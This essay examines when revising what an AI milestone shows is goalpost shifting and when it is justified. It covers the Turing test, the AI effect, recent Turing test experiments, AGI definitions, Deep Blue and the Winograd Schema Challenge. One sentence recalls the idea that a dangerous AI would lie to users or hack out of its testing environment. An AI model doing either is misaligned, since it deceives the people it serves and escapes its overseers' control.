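# Goalpost Shifting and Legitimate Revision After AI Milestones Are Passed

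## What happens when an AI milestone is passed

Goalpost shifting, in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), means changing what a test was supposed to show, after a machine has passed it, in order to keep a conclusion one already held. Doubters of AI have been accused of it over checkers, chess, conversation, poetry and mathematics. The accusation is easy to make and sometimes unfair, because tests do turn out to measure something other than what their designers intended, and a person who notices this afterwards and says so is learning from evidence. The two cases look much alike from the outside, since in both a person said a feat would matter and, after a machine performed it, says it matters less.

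A *milestone* is a task or event that someone names in advance as evidence about how capable or dangerous AI has become. *Legitimate revision* means changing what one takes a milestone to show because of evidence about how a system passed it, and updating one's other beliefs accordingly. People tend to forget the second step. For example, someone who decides that a conversation test was too easy has learned something about conversation, and has probably also learned that they are not very good at guessing which tasks need intelligence. They should therefore be less sure of the next test they propose.

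Goalpost shifting depends on a purpose and legitimate revision depends on evidence and follow-through, so the two definitions are not exact opposites. A careless revision may be neither, and someone who badly wants to keep a conclusion may also have found a good reason to keep it. Because motives are hard to see, it is better to start with what is on the record, such as what the person said before the result came in.

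### Why people name milestones

People name milestones because the questions they care about are too vague or too heated to answer directly. The standard example is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is the person. In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, a dialogue by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, one character says that the original question carries too many emotional connotations and that Turing wanted to put it in less emotional terms.

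People who disagree about whether machines will ever think, or whether AI is dangerous, can still agree in advance on an observation that would settle the question. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), recalls that in 2010 it seemed easy to say what a dangerous AI would do, such as lie to users to achieve its goals or hack its way out of its testing environment.

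Passing a milestone can also have financial consequences. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means a system with roughly the range of human cognitive ability, but OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, an expert panel must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has achieved AGI. In *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, published in Scientific American, the journalist Deni Ellis Béchard describes the arrangement and asks how the panel is supposed to decide.

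A milestone can settle a dispute only if both sides interpret it the same way beforehand, and often they don't. In the early 1980s, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that whether Japan's programme to build intelligent computers was very ambitious depended on the standard. By the standard that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, seemed to hold 25 years earlier, there was not much left to do. But if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings, the prospects for anything like full success were very dim. Both standards had existed from the start, so neither side had shifted the goalposts.

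### Accepting, denying, reinterpreting

Suppose a system passes a clear milestone. The person who named the milestone had reasoned that if a machine does X, then some conclusion C holds, such as that the machine is intelligent or dangerous. That person can now accept C, deny that the machine really did X, or give up the claim that X implies C.

When Béchard asks a friend when AI will achieve humanlike intelligence, the friend replies that it already has, and that most people in 1995 would agree if they could see today's systems.

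One response to a claimed milestone is to deny that it was passed. In 2024 the Japanese startup Sakana presented an "AI scientist", a program that runs computing experiments and writes them up as papers. Its creators said that the papers met the bar for NeurIPS, a leading computer science conference. Alexander points out that the only judge was another AI, which, as he understands it, accepted just one paper out of eighty. Anyone who had said "I'll be impressed when an AI gets a paper into NeurIPS" didn't have to explain why they weren't impressed, because it hadn't happened.

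The question of goalpost shifting arises only when someone gives up the link between X and C. Someone who accepts the conclusion has not moved the goalposts, and a dispute about whether the machine did X is a factual one that a better-run test can usually settle.

It can be hard to tell whether someone is denying that a milestone was passed or reinterpreting what it meant. In the 2010s several AI scientists said that a machine without true understanding would never solve Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun whose referent the reader has to work out. Then one of OpenAI's GPT models solved them easily. According to Alexander, the scientists replied that the training data might have contained all the known examples. If the milestone was to solve schemas the system had never seen, this reply is a denial, and someone could check it by writing new ones. If the milestone was only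 to solve the schemas, the reply is a reinterpretation, though perhaps a sensible one. Alexander adds that, as far as he knows, nobody still claims that GPT models can't use pronouns correctly, and nobody would identify that skill with the true nature of intellect either. So the milestone lost its meaning even though the complaint about the data no longer had force, and that loss of meaning is what needs a justification.

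People can also say nothing when a milestone is passed. Alexander forecast in 2024 that language models would pass the Turing test, if they hadn't already, and that no one would care. Béchard reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed in 2025 and that the achievement barely made the news. People who silently drop a milestone still reinterpret it, but they give no reason that others can check.

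### The AI effect

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Its best-known statement is a remark the computer scientist Larry Tesler made around 1970, usually quoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Hofstadter included it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Tesler says in his *CV* that his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

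The popular version is about the name of a research field, and products do lose that name as they spread. Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) describes a field that appeared to have achieved very little, although much of its research had produced useful and widespread technologies. Someone who calls a speech recogniser "software" instead of "AI" hasn't taken back any claim. Tesler's own version is about the concept of intelligence, and people who revise that concept do take something back. His explanation is that many people define humanity partly by its allegedly unique intelligence, so for them whatever a machine can do must be something else. He says the same of whatever an animal can do, so the habit would not be limited to computers.

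Every time somebody got a computer to play good checkers, or to solve simple but relatively informal problems, a "chorus of critics" said that this was not thinking, according to a sentence usually credited to Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* and reproduced in Daring Fireball's *The AI Effect* (2016). McCorduck saw these reactions firsthand. In 2002, the roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly observed that people tend to regard a system as just computation once they understand it. After the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, most people concluded only that chess could be reduced to calculation, according to American Heritage.

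McCorduck's guess about why this happens is close to Tesler's. In her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), she finds the dispute over whether machines really think tiresome, and points out that birds and airplanes both fly even though they don't work in exactly the same way. The disputants tell her that they aren't defending human superiority, but worry that machines that don't think like us won't share our values. Their fury makes her suspect that they are defending human superiority after all. In a short piece for the website Edge, she blames a generation of Western intellectuals who took their identity mainly from their intelligence.

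She may be right, but people also get furious about things that are true, so the fury is weak evidence. Much of the historical evidence for the AI effect is similarly weak, consisting of remarks by people who worked in the field or were fond of it, and who were tired of hearing its results dismissed. The remarks show that the experience was familiar, but not how often it occurred or how often the critics had a point. Psychologists have since tested the tendency in experiments, which provide better evidence.

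Another problem with the "chorus" is that goalpost shifting requires the same person to have held one standard before the milestone and another after it. Simon, an enthusiast, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but the people who were unimpressed 40 years later may never have agreed with him that it would mean much. Some critics say openly that no such feat would count. One of them, writing in The American Scholar, starts from Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century remark that a computing machine can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Because that includes *everything* we know how to order, the critic says, computers keep performing feats that look like thinking while critics go on denying that they think. This writer hasn't shifted the goalposts, though it's fair to complain that it's hard to see which feat could ever change the writer's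 mind.

Insiders also reinterpret AI's achievements. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, told an interviewer that its successes amounted to "dumb specialists in small domains", a remark that American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* quotes. Béchard credits Hofstadter with the argument that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" whenever machines reach a new ability, to preserve humanity's distinction. Yet in a profile that Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* excerpts, Hofstadter says "so what?" of Deep Blue's chess, because it reveals nothing about how people play. His response looks exactly like the AI effect he helped make famous, though it is consistent if insight into the human mind was all he ever wanted from AI.

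### Who is to blame

Alexander offers three explanations for why AI keeps passing milestones without convincing anyone. He endorses all three, though what is at fault is very different in each.

It may be unexpectedly easy to mimic intelligence without having it. Alexander's example is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist with simple text processing. McCorduck describes a similar case at Stanford in 1965, when the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov tried a program called Doctor. He knew he was typing to a computer, but he was soon telling it his worries about his wife and children while embarrassed students looked on. If a program passes a milestone through mimicry, the milestone had a *narrow solution*, a way to pass it without the general ability it was meant to detect. It is fair to point this out, and the person who named the milestone made an honest mistake and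 should be warier next time.

People may also be too proud ever to call a machine intelligent, which is roughly what Tesler and McCorduck thought. In that case revising the milestone is unjustified, because people would have refused whatever the machine did and however it did it. This suggests a way to tell pride from a justified complaint about mimicry. A person who objects to a narrow solution should be able to describe a way of passing that would have convinced them, and to stick to that description. But a proud critic can still be right, as anyone who called ELIZA a simple trick was, so identifying a critic's motives doesn't settle whether the milestone was any good.

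Alexander's remaining explanation is that intelligence always breaks down into parts that don't themselves seem intelligent, such as search, statistics or pattern matching. Only minds whose workings nobody understands yet still seem magical. Brooks's remark fits this explanation. On this account, nobody did anything wrong by feeling let down, but "it's only pattern matching" stops being a reason to dismiss a machine, because a brain would presumably look no better on inspection. Someone who keeps using the phrase against machines while exempting people does deserve blame. The explanation also undermines the expectation that some feat will finally reveal *real* intelligence, since there may be nothing further to reveal.

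To Alexander, one advance taken alone feels like a cheap trick, while many taken together feel like "culpable moving of goalposts". When he considers the question as soberly as he can, he suspects that intelligence is made of unintelligent parts. Ten justified revisions are still justified when taken together, but they show that the reviser has been wrong ten times about which tasks need intelligence and should be less confident about the eleventh. The objection that a system only does one thing was a good reply to a chess program, but it is a poor reply to a single system that handles poetry, chess, mathematics and music. Alexander thought in 2024 that such a system might already exist.

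### Who faces the charge, and how to judge it

The charge of goalpost shifting is usually made against *skeptics*, people who doubt that current AI systems have, or are close to, general intelligence. It can apply equally to people who say that AGI has arrived. They may have chosen their definition because current systems meet it, which also shifts the goalposts. They have several definitions to choose from. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, whereas Béchard describes it as the ability to understand, learn and act across many domains with a human mind's flexibility. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

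Some people warn that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe. Their critics call them "alarmists", a label that implies the alarm is false, and may accuse them of replacing each fear that fails to come true with a new one. The people giving the warnings can accuse their critics of dismissing danger signs that would once have frightened anyone.

A judge can put the same four questions to all of these people:

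1. **What did the person claim beforehand?** The words matter, and so does who said them. Nobody has to answer for a milestone that somebody else named.
2. **How did the system pass the milestone?** A narrow solution is a reason to revise. A suspicion that there must have been one is a reason to go and look.
3. **How far should belief move?** This depends on how much more probable the pass was if the hypothesis (that AI is close to general intelligence, say) is true than if it is false. A weak milestone should move belief only a little, but a little is more than nothing.
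4. **Is the replacement a real test?** The person should be able to say what a system would have to do to pass the new milestone, and what they will conclude if one does.

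## Finding out what was claimed beforehand

Charges of goalpost shifting often rest on a paraphrase, which can leave out part of the original claim. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, quotes a 1949 lecture in which the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said we could not agree that a machine equals a brain until it produced a sonnet or concerto out of its own thoughts and feelings, and not "by the chance fall of symbols". Language models now write sonnets, so someone who remembers only the sonnet could accuse Jefferson's followers of changing the standard. But Jefferson included the requirement about thoughts and feelings before any machine had written a sonnet. Turing fairly objected that nobody could check such a condition, but that is a fault in the original claim and doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

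A past claim may also have been about one particular machine. Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed but never finished, "has no pretensions to originate anything". Turing agrees with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark doesn't rule out later machines that could think for themselves. Someone who treats it as a verdict on all computers is making a new claim and attributing it to her.

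So before accusing anyone, a judge needs the person's own words, the date, the machine they had in mind, and any conditions they attached.

### Four claims that look alike

Even if the record shows that somebody's exact words were "the Turing test is the one that counts", they could have meant at least four things, and a pass has different consequences for each.

They may have meant that passing is *sufficient* for general intelligence, so any machine that passes has it. If a machine then passes, they can't keep this claim and still deny that the machine has general intelligence.

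They may have meant that passing is *necessary*, so that a machine that can't pass isn't generally intelligent. A machine that is plainly intelligent but can't pass would refute this claim. A pass doesn't refute it, but does remove one reason to doubt that the machine is intelligent. The speaker can then name a further requirement without inconsistency, because they never said there was only one, just as an employer who requires a driving licence hasn't promised the job to everyone who can drive.

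The people who made the claim may have meant that a pass would be *evidence* of intelligence. In that case, a pass doesn't refute their view outright, but they should become more confident that the machine is intelligent. A small change is enough if they called the evidence weak, but if they called it strong and then didn't change their minds at all, they have gone back on what they said.

Or they may only have predicted that *no machine will pass*. A pass refutes this completely but doesn't settle whether the machine is intelligent. Turing heard such predictions often enough to give them their own heading. He describes them as taking the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", and his examples of X include using words properly, having a sense of humour, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He adds that people usually offer no support for these statements.

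When people do give reasons for predicting that machines will fail, a machine's success can refute more than the prediction. Suppose someone says "no machine will ever hold a conversation, because conversation takes understanding". That reason implies that anything that can converse understands. If a machine then holds a conversation, the speaker has to admit that the prediction was wrong, and also has to accept either that the machine understands or that conversation doesn't take understanding. Many people admit only that the prediction was wrong.

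Much of the confusion about what someone claimed comes from the word "requires." "Chess requires intelligence" means that a good chess player must be intelligent, so playing chess well is sufficient for intelligence. "Intelligence requires chess" would mean that playing chess is necessary for intelligence, which hardly anyone believes. The two are easy to mix up in a quick exchange, and critics then hold a person to the converse of what they said.

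### What Turing claimed

The game in Turing's paper differs a little from the one people remember. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator tries to work out from their typed answers which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often when a machine takes the man's place. His standard is therefore a comparison between two error rates, with no fixed pass mark.

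Turing treats success in the imitation game as sufficient for thinking, but not necessary. He considers the objection that a machine might think very differently from a person and so imitate one badly. He calls this objection "a very strong one" and replies only that we needn't be troubled by it if a machine does play the game well. A failure would therefore show little, and Turing's standard doesn't imply that a machine that fails can't think.

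It is harder to say what passing the test would show. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with the game, so strictly speaking a pass answers only the replacement question. But he plainly hoped it would show more. In his reply to Jefferson, he points out that we can't directly observe other people's thoughts either, and that we rely on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He imagines a machine that writes a sonnet and then defends its word choices under questioning, and doubts that Jefferson would dismiss it as an easy contrivance. The most natural reading is that we should extend the same courtesy to a machine that passes. That is a substantial claim, though weaker than the claim that the machine has general intelligence.

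Turing also made two forecasts. He thought that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of around a billion binary digits (about 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He also believed that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Neither forecast came true on time, and people still dispute whether machines think.

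The 70 per cent figure has since been used as a pass mark. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, note that Turing set no strict threshold and that later interpreters often cite one of roughly 67 to 70 per cent. In 2014, according to *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts* (2025), the chatbot Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of the test in London by convincing 33 per cent of the judges that it was human. That narrowly meets Turing's forecast, but an interrogator who is right two times out of three is still doing much better than guessing. People who were unimpressed by Goostman were therefore rejecting Turing's forecast for the year 2000 as a pass mark, not abandoning his test.

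### The three-party experiment

The Turing test pass that barely made the news in 2025 came from an experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) is the peer-reviewed version. An interrogator chatted by text with two "witnesses", a person and a machine, at the same time on a split screen, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited two separate groups, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness. That gave 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

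Some language models got only a short prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and that their goal was to convince the interrogator they were human, and gave them a few useful facts such as recent news. Others also got a *persona*, an instruction to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA served as a check on whether the interrogators were paying attention. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

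| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a pass as a score not significantly below 50 per cent, the score that guessing would produce. Interrogators in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person significantly more often than chance. LLaMa's 45 per cent with the undergraduates is a much weaker pass. It rests on 108 games, and although it was not significantly different from 50 per cent, that doesn't show that the interrogators were guessing.

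The objection that the persona disqualifies the result has some force, because without it both models clearly failed with the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that a language model with none would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. Turing's 1950 paper supports them on this point. He asks whether a computer can play the game given enough storage, enough speed and "an appropriate programme", and he never required the machine to work out for itself how to seem human.

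The conversations match Turing's paper less well. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move, whereas Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures", which he says is increasingly humanlikeness. He and Jones haven't withdrawn the hypotheses they registered before collecting data, which were about whether interrogators could tell the witnesses apart, even though his comment sounds as if he is playing down his own milestone.

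### Was it the same test?

People who doubt the result often say that the test wasn't done properly. Only some of the conditions they set go back to Turing. Rahimov and colleagues give the longest list of conditions. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) adds a proposal to run the test in two phases, the first to find the people best at spotting machines and the second with only those people as judges.

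| Condition | Turing, 1950 | Jones and Bergen | What others have asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Five minutes, in the forecast only | Five minutes, then fifteen in a repeat | Longer conversations |
| Judges | An "average interrogator", in the forecast only | Undergraduates and online workers | Experienced people, subject experts, judges with proven skill |
| Roles | One role for each player | Everyone was both interrogator and witness | Fixed roles with separate instructions |
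| Incentive | None stated | No bonus for a right answer | A bonus, plus a quiz to weed out inattentive players |
| Medium | Typed text | Typed text, 300 characters a message | Internet access, help from other AIs, voice and video |

Turing doesn't mention expert judges, bonuses or internet access, so a person who requires them is proposing a harder test. That may be a good idea, and it is misleading only when they say that AI "hasn't passed the Turing test" and let the audience assume they mean the 1950 version. Fixed roles are closer to Turing's description, and Rahimov and colleagues are reasonably worried about letting participants swap roles. They point out that interrogators got worse at detecting the AI over successive rounds, and that about a quarter of the verdicts on ELIZA were wrong, which shouldn't happen if people understand the task and are trying.

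Jones and Bergen have since tested the complaint about length, the only one anyone has checked directly. They repeated the experiment with 205 online workers and a compulsory fifteen minutes, which nearly tripled the number of messages. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time and LLaMa 56 per cent, both with the persona, and ELIZA 17 per cent. This answers anyone whose stated objection was that five minutes is too short. They can still ask for an hour, but they should explain what it would reveal that fifteen minutes didn't.

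There is also evidence on the other side. Rahimov and colleagues built a version of the Turing test with fixed roles, a quiz and a fifty-cent bonus for both humans if the interrogator correctly identified the machine. They report that an ordinary language model that passes a simple two-minute version fails this one. The harder version lasted only five minutes, so the model did not fail because the test ran longer than Turing's five minutes. They also cite a study by Temtsin and colleagues with no time limit, in which interrogators identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine in 97 per cent of cases. GPT-4 Turbo is older than the models that passed, so the difference may be due to the model as much as the method.

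A Finnish study shows a better way to disagree about test conditions, which is to fix the criterion for a pass before running the test. The researchers expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, which the researchers counted as a pass despite their expectation. A sample of 36 games is too small to rule out that the judges were moderately better than chance, but nobody has to argue about what result the researchers would have accepted.

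Rahimov and colleagues also write that if an AI stayed indistinguishable from a person across diverse, extended and complex interactions, this would be robust evidence of human-level intelligence, at least in the virtual world. This is a strong claim about evidence, so it would be fair to quote it back to them if a system did this and they remained unconvinced.

### What "they" said

A charge of goalpost shifting can combine different people's views into a change of mind that none of them had. In one familiar version, "they" said a machine that could hold a conversation would be thinking, and now that one can, "they" say it's only imitation. Turing proposed the test, and Jefferson had already objected to mere "artificial signalling" the year before. People who talk about imitation today may be agreeing with Jefferson.

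In *Summits and Goalposts*, an academic who blogs as gus1365199 makes a related complaint about the remark that "we of course keep moving the goalposts", which he or she considers half right and too quick. The trouble with "we" is that a group's standard can rise while every member's standard stays the same. Suppose a hundred people in 1990 doubt that machines can think. Thirty say that championship chess would convince them, thirty say fluent conversation, and forty say nothing less than doing any job a person can do. In 1997 a computer wins at chess, and thirty people change their minds as promised. In 2025 computers pass for human in conversation, and thirty more do the same. The remaining skeptics are the forty who wanted the most from the beginning. An observer who never tracked individuals would report that the skeptics used to talk about chess, then conversation, and now jobs, and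 would suspect them of cheating, even though all hundred kept their word.

Real skeptics surely behave less well than this. But remarks by "the skeptics" at two dates look the same whether people moved their standards or the easily convinced stopped being skeptics. To tell the difference, a judge has to follow the same person over time, so a long signed record like that of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more useful than any number of anonymous quotations. Polls of the public at two dates could show whether Turing was right about educated opinion, but not whether anyone had gone back on a promise.

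An organisation that publishes in its own name can fairly be expected to be consistent. In a 2026 essay, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner lists two definitions of AGI from OpenAI alone: systems "generally smarter than humans", and the charter's definition, which is about economically valuable work. If OpenAI announces AGI under one definition, people are entitled to ask whether it has met the other. This would be less fair with the next pair on her list, in which Google DeepMind speaks of "most cognitive tasks" and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, of "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", because a company and its head may define AGI differently without either having changed their definition.

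### Terms that blur close up

Sometimes even a complete record doesn't settle what someone claimed, because the words had no exact meaning when they used them. Someone who said in 2010 that AGI was far away, and who now looks at a system that writes good software but bungles simple errands, may not know whether this is what they meant. If they decide it isn't, they are making a distinction they didn't need before, and they haven't necessarily broken a commitment or learned anything about the system.

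Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts. In the early 2000s the term contrasted an imagined general system with the narrow ones of the day, which read zip codes or filtered spam. General systems were so far off that every definition pointed in the same direction. She thinks the differences might never have mattered if AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee to that of a human, because a system would then have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, AI's abilities turned out to be uneven, and today's best systems meet some people's definitions but fall well short of others'. One definition she lists, from the AI researcher François Chollet, is about learning new skills efficiently. Another, from an early book on the subject, requires a program with its own "thoughts, worries, feelings". In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd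 considers a definition on which you would prefer to hire an AI over a human for almost any job. He says it clearly isn't met, though he doesn't mind if you call Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI.

People can also hold a criterion without knowing it until a machine comes close. *Summits and Goalposts* describes a seminar on whether a chatbot can be a friend. One student had close friendships with people they knew only through text, which seemed to show that text was enough. But the student realised they had always assumed that friends would meet if one travelled near the other, which a chatbot can't do, and that they would have been hurt if a friend had come to a nearby town without getting in touch.

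This case is convincing because the student would have applied the criterion to people long before chatbots existed, and that can be checked. The same check works on less sympathetic examples. If a critic says that real poetry has to come from lived experience, we can ask whether they ever marked down a human poet for writing about a war he hadn't seen. A criterion that has only ever been applied to machines is probably new.

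Vagueness causes problems even when the speaker is honest. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the shared term creates an "illusion of consensus" and that underspecified concepts lead, among other problems, to claims that nobody can refute. This protects enthusiasts as much as skeptics, because no result can refute "AGI is here" or "AGI is nowhere near" if the speaker can decide afterwards what "AGI" means.

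But a vague term still has clear cases. Toner says that ChatGPT was not human-level in most ways when it was released in 2022, but was clearly general in a way that earlier systems weren't. So someone who had only ever used "AGI" to mean "not narrow" should have said in 2022 that AGI had arrived, or that they now wanted the word to mean something more.

Readers can also hold people to a vague claim without defining its terms. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* grants that nobody agrees on a definition of AGI but argues that this misses the point, because if AGI were so momentous, its arrival should be obvious. The essay concludes that AGI isn't a milestone at all, but the argument is useful even to someone who rejects that conclusion. Anyone who predicted that AGI would transform the world on arrival made one definite claim about it. If they now say that it has arrived, they need to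 point to the transformation or admit that they were wrong about what AGI would do.

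## Finding out how the milestone was passed

"The task turned out to have a narrower solution" is a factual claim about how a particular machine works. It may well be true, but whoever makes it should be able to say what the narrower solution was and how they know. They can test the claim by inspecting the machine's method, changing the task slightly, setting new problems, and trying the same machine on something unrelated.

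### Four checks

Inspecting a method means finding out how the system gets from a problem to an answer, and how much of that work its builders did. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that solved 84.2 per cent of a set of Winograd schemas, which are ambiguous-pronoun puzzles, when people prepared the sentences and background knowledge by hand. When software prepared the sentences instead, the program solved fewer than half, so much of the first score depended on the people's work. The same question of whose work a score measures arises when testers wrap a model in extra software, or a "harness", for the ARC-AGI puzzles.

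Inspection works best when somebody wrote down the system's rules, but nobody wrote the rules of a large language model. Training adjusted its billions of internal numbers until it predicted text well, and knowing that doesn't tell a judge how it answered a particular question. The judge has to infer the method from the system's behaviour, using the other checks.

A close variant changes something that shouldn't matter to anyone who has the ability. One Winograd schema begins with Bob paying for Charlie's college education. If the tester has Charlie pay for Bob's, the right answer should swap too. Kocijan and colleagues note that swapping the two candidates didn't hurt the performance of a rule-based program from 2018, but did hurt that of systems that used neural networks. Such a drop in performance suggests that a system depends on surface details, if people find the variant no harder than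 the original.

Fresh items are new problems of the same kind that can't have appeared in the system's training data. A program from 2015 scored 69 per cent on one selection of schemas but did no better than chance when other researchers tested it on a different selection. For a model trained on much of the internet, only unpublished problems are sure to be fresh. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who co-wrote the 2022 paper, created 60 schemas in 2015 and had still not published them when the paper appeared.

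A fresh test of a hundred schemas is plenty to distinguish a guesser, who gets 50 per cent, from a person, who gets about 95. Small margins above chance are less informative. If ten programs guess at random on the standard set of 273 sentences, the best of them has a more than one-in-three chance of scoring above 55 per cent.

The last check is to give the same system unrelated tasks without letting its builders rebuild it. This comes closest to what people wanted to know when they named the milestone, because a sign of general intelligence is supposed to be evidence of ability on other tasks too.

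### Chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that any programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and that one of them might be bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. He was treating unbeatable chess as sufficient for general intelligence. He gave up that view after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, and he told a meeting at Google in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong".

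Deep Blue's designers published its method. According to Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, the machine had 30 linked processors and 480 chips built only for chess. One processor searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to the other processors, which searched a few moves further and passed their own positions to the chips. The chips searched the last few moves and scored each final position. In searches that lasted more than a minute during the 1997 match, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's speed at two positions a second.

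The score for a position was essentially a sum of values for about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on a file with no pawns in its way. The team created or tuned the large majority by hand. After losing to Kasparov in 1996, they decided the search was good enough and spent most of their time on the scoring, adding patterns in response to particular mistakes. One rule, which gave a rook partial credit when the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn, was critical in the second game of the rematch. Grandmasters also wrote a book of about 4,000 opening positions, and a database of 700,000 grandmaster games steered the machine towards moves strong players had favoured.

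"Brute force" is therefore a simplification. Campbell and colleagues designed the search to follow forcing sequences much further than quiet ones. The machine also contained a lot of chess judgement, but it came from the team and its grandmasters and applied only to chess. The judgement's source and narrowness support Hofstadter's revision better than the machine's raw speed does. A program that searched just as fast but had learned for itself what makes a good position would have been harder to dismiss.

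The other checks give mixed results, which is a reason to do more than one. Deep Blue did well on fresh items. Chess games soon reach positions that nobody has seen, and none of the openings the team had prepared for Kasparov came up in the 1997 match, so it was not just replaying memorized games. But it would have failed on close variants of chess. Each chip generated moves with an eight-by-eight array of circuits, one for each square, and a slightly larger board would have needed new chips.

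Deep Blue couldn't do unrelated tasks or even answer questions about chess. *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, which Davis wrote after Kasparov won the 1996 match, points out that Deep Blue couldn't answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis thought Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to see where the machine was weak. He added that this ability would matter just as much if a later program beat everyone at chess. He wrote this before Kasparov lost the 1997 match, so he didn't invent the argument to explain away that defeat, but the argument also meant that no chess result could have counted against his view.

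### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Davis went on to write most of the puzzles for the Winograd Schema Challenge, which was supposed to be harder to cheat. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2010 as a better measure of understanding than the Turing test. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The question is what is too large. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

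The pairing was the main defence against shortcuts. A program that relied on a clue unaffected by the changed word, such as which noun was nearest, would be right about one sentence and wrong about its twin. Since the test used one of the two at random, the program would score 50 per cent. The rules also excluded sentences that a program could solve from the meaning of a single word (pills can't be pregnant) or from words that often occur together ("racecar" and "fast"). The remaining sentences seemed to require knowledge about the world. To solve the trophy sentence, you have to know something about sizes and containers, and to solve the one about Bob and Charlie, you have to know that people are usually grateful when someone pays for their education.

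Some people doubted this from the start. Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the test would attract clever engineers who would solve it "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". He seems to have learned from chess, since he now distrusted the kind of inference he had made in 1979. In 2012 Craig Boutilier, another AI researcher, asked the test's creators whether a system's success would, by itself, convince them that it was intelligent. That is a good question to ask anyone who proposes a milestone, before the result is known.

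The challenge remained difficult for several years. The only competition, held in 2016, used 60 pronoun problems of a looser kind. Six systems entered, and the best scored 58 per cent. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance. Scores then rose very quickly. In the table, "fine-tuned" means that researchers gave a language model extra training on problems like those in the test. WinoGrande is a much larger set of similar problems. Paid online workers wrote them, and researchers then filtered out the easy ones.

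| System | Year | Extra training for the task | Standard set (273 sentences) | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 2018 | None | 57.1% | Not reported |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | None | 70.7% | Not reported |
| BERT | 2019 | Fine-tuned | 72.5% | Not reported |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | Fine-tuned | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | None | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| T5 | 2021 | Fine-tuned | Not reported | 91.3% |
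| People | | | 92.1% (on part of the set) | 94% |

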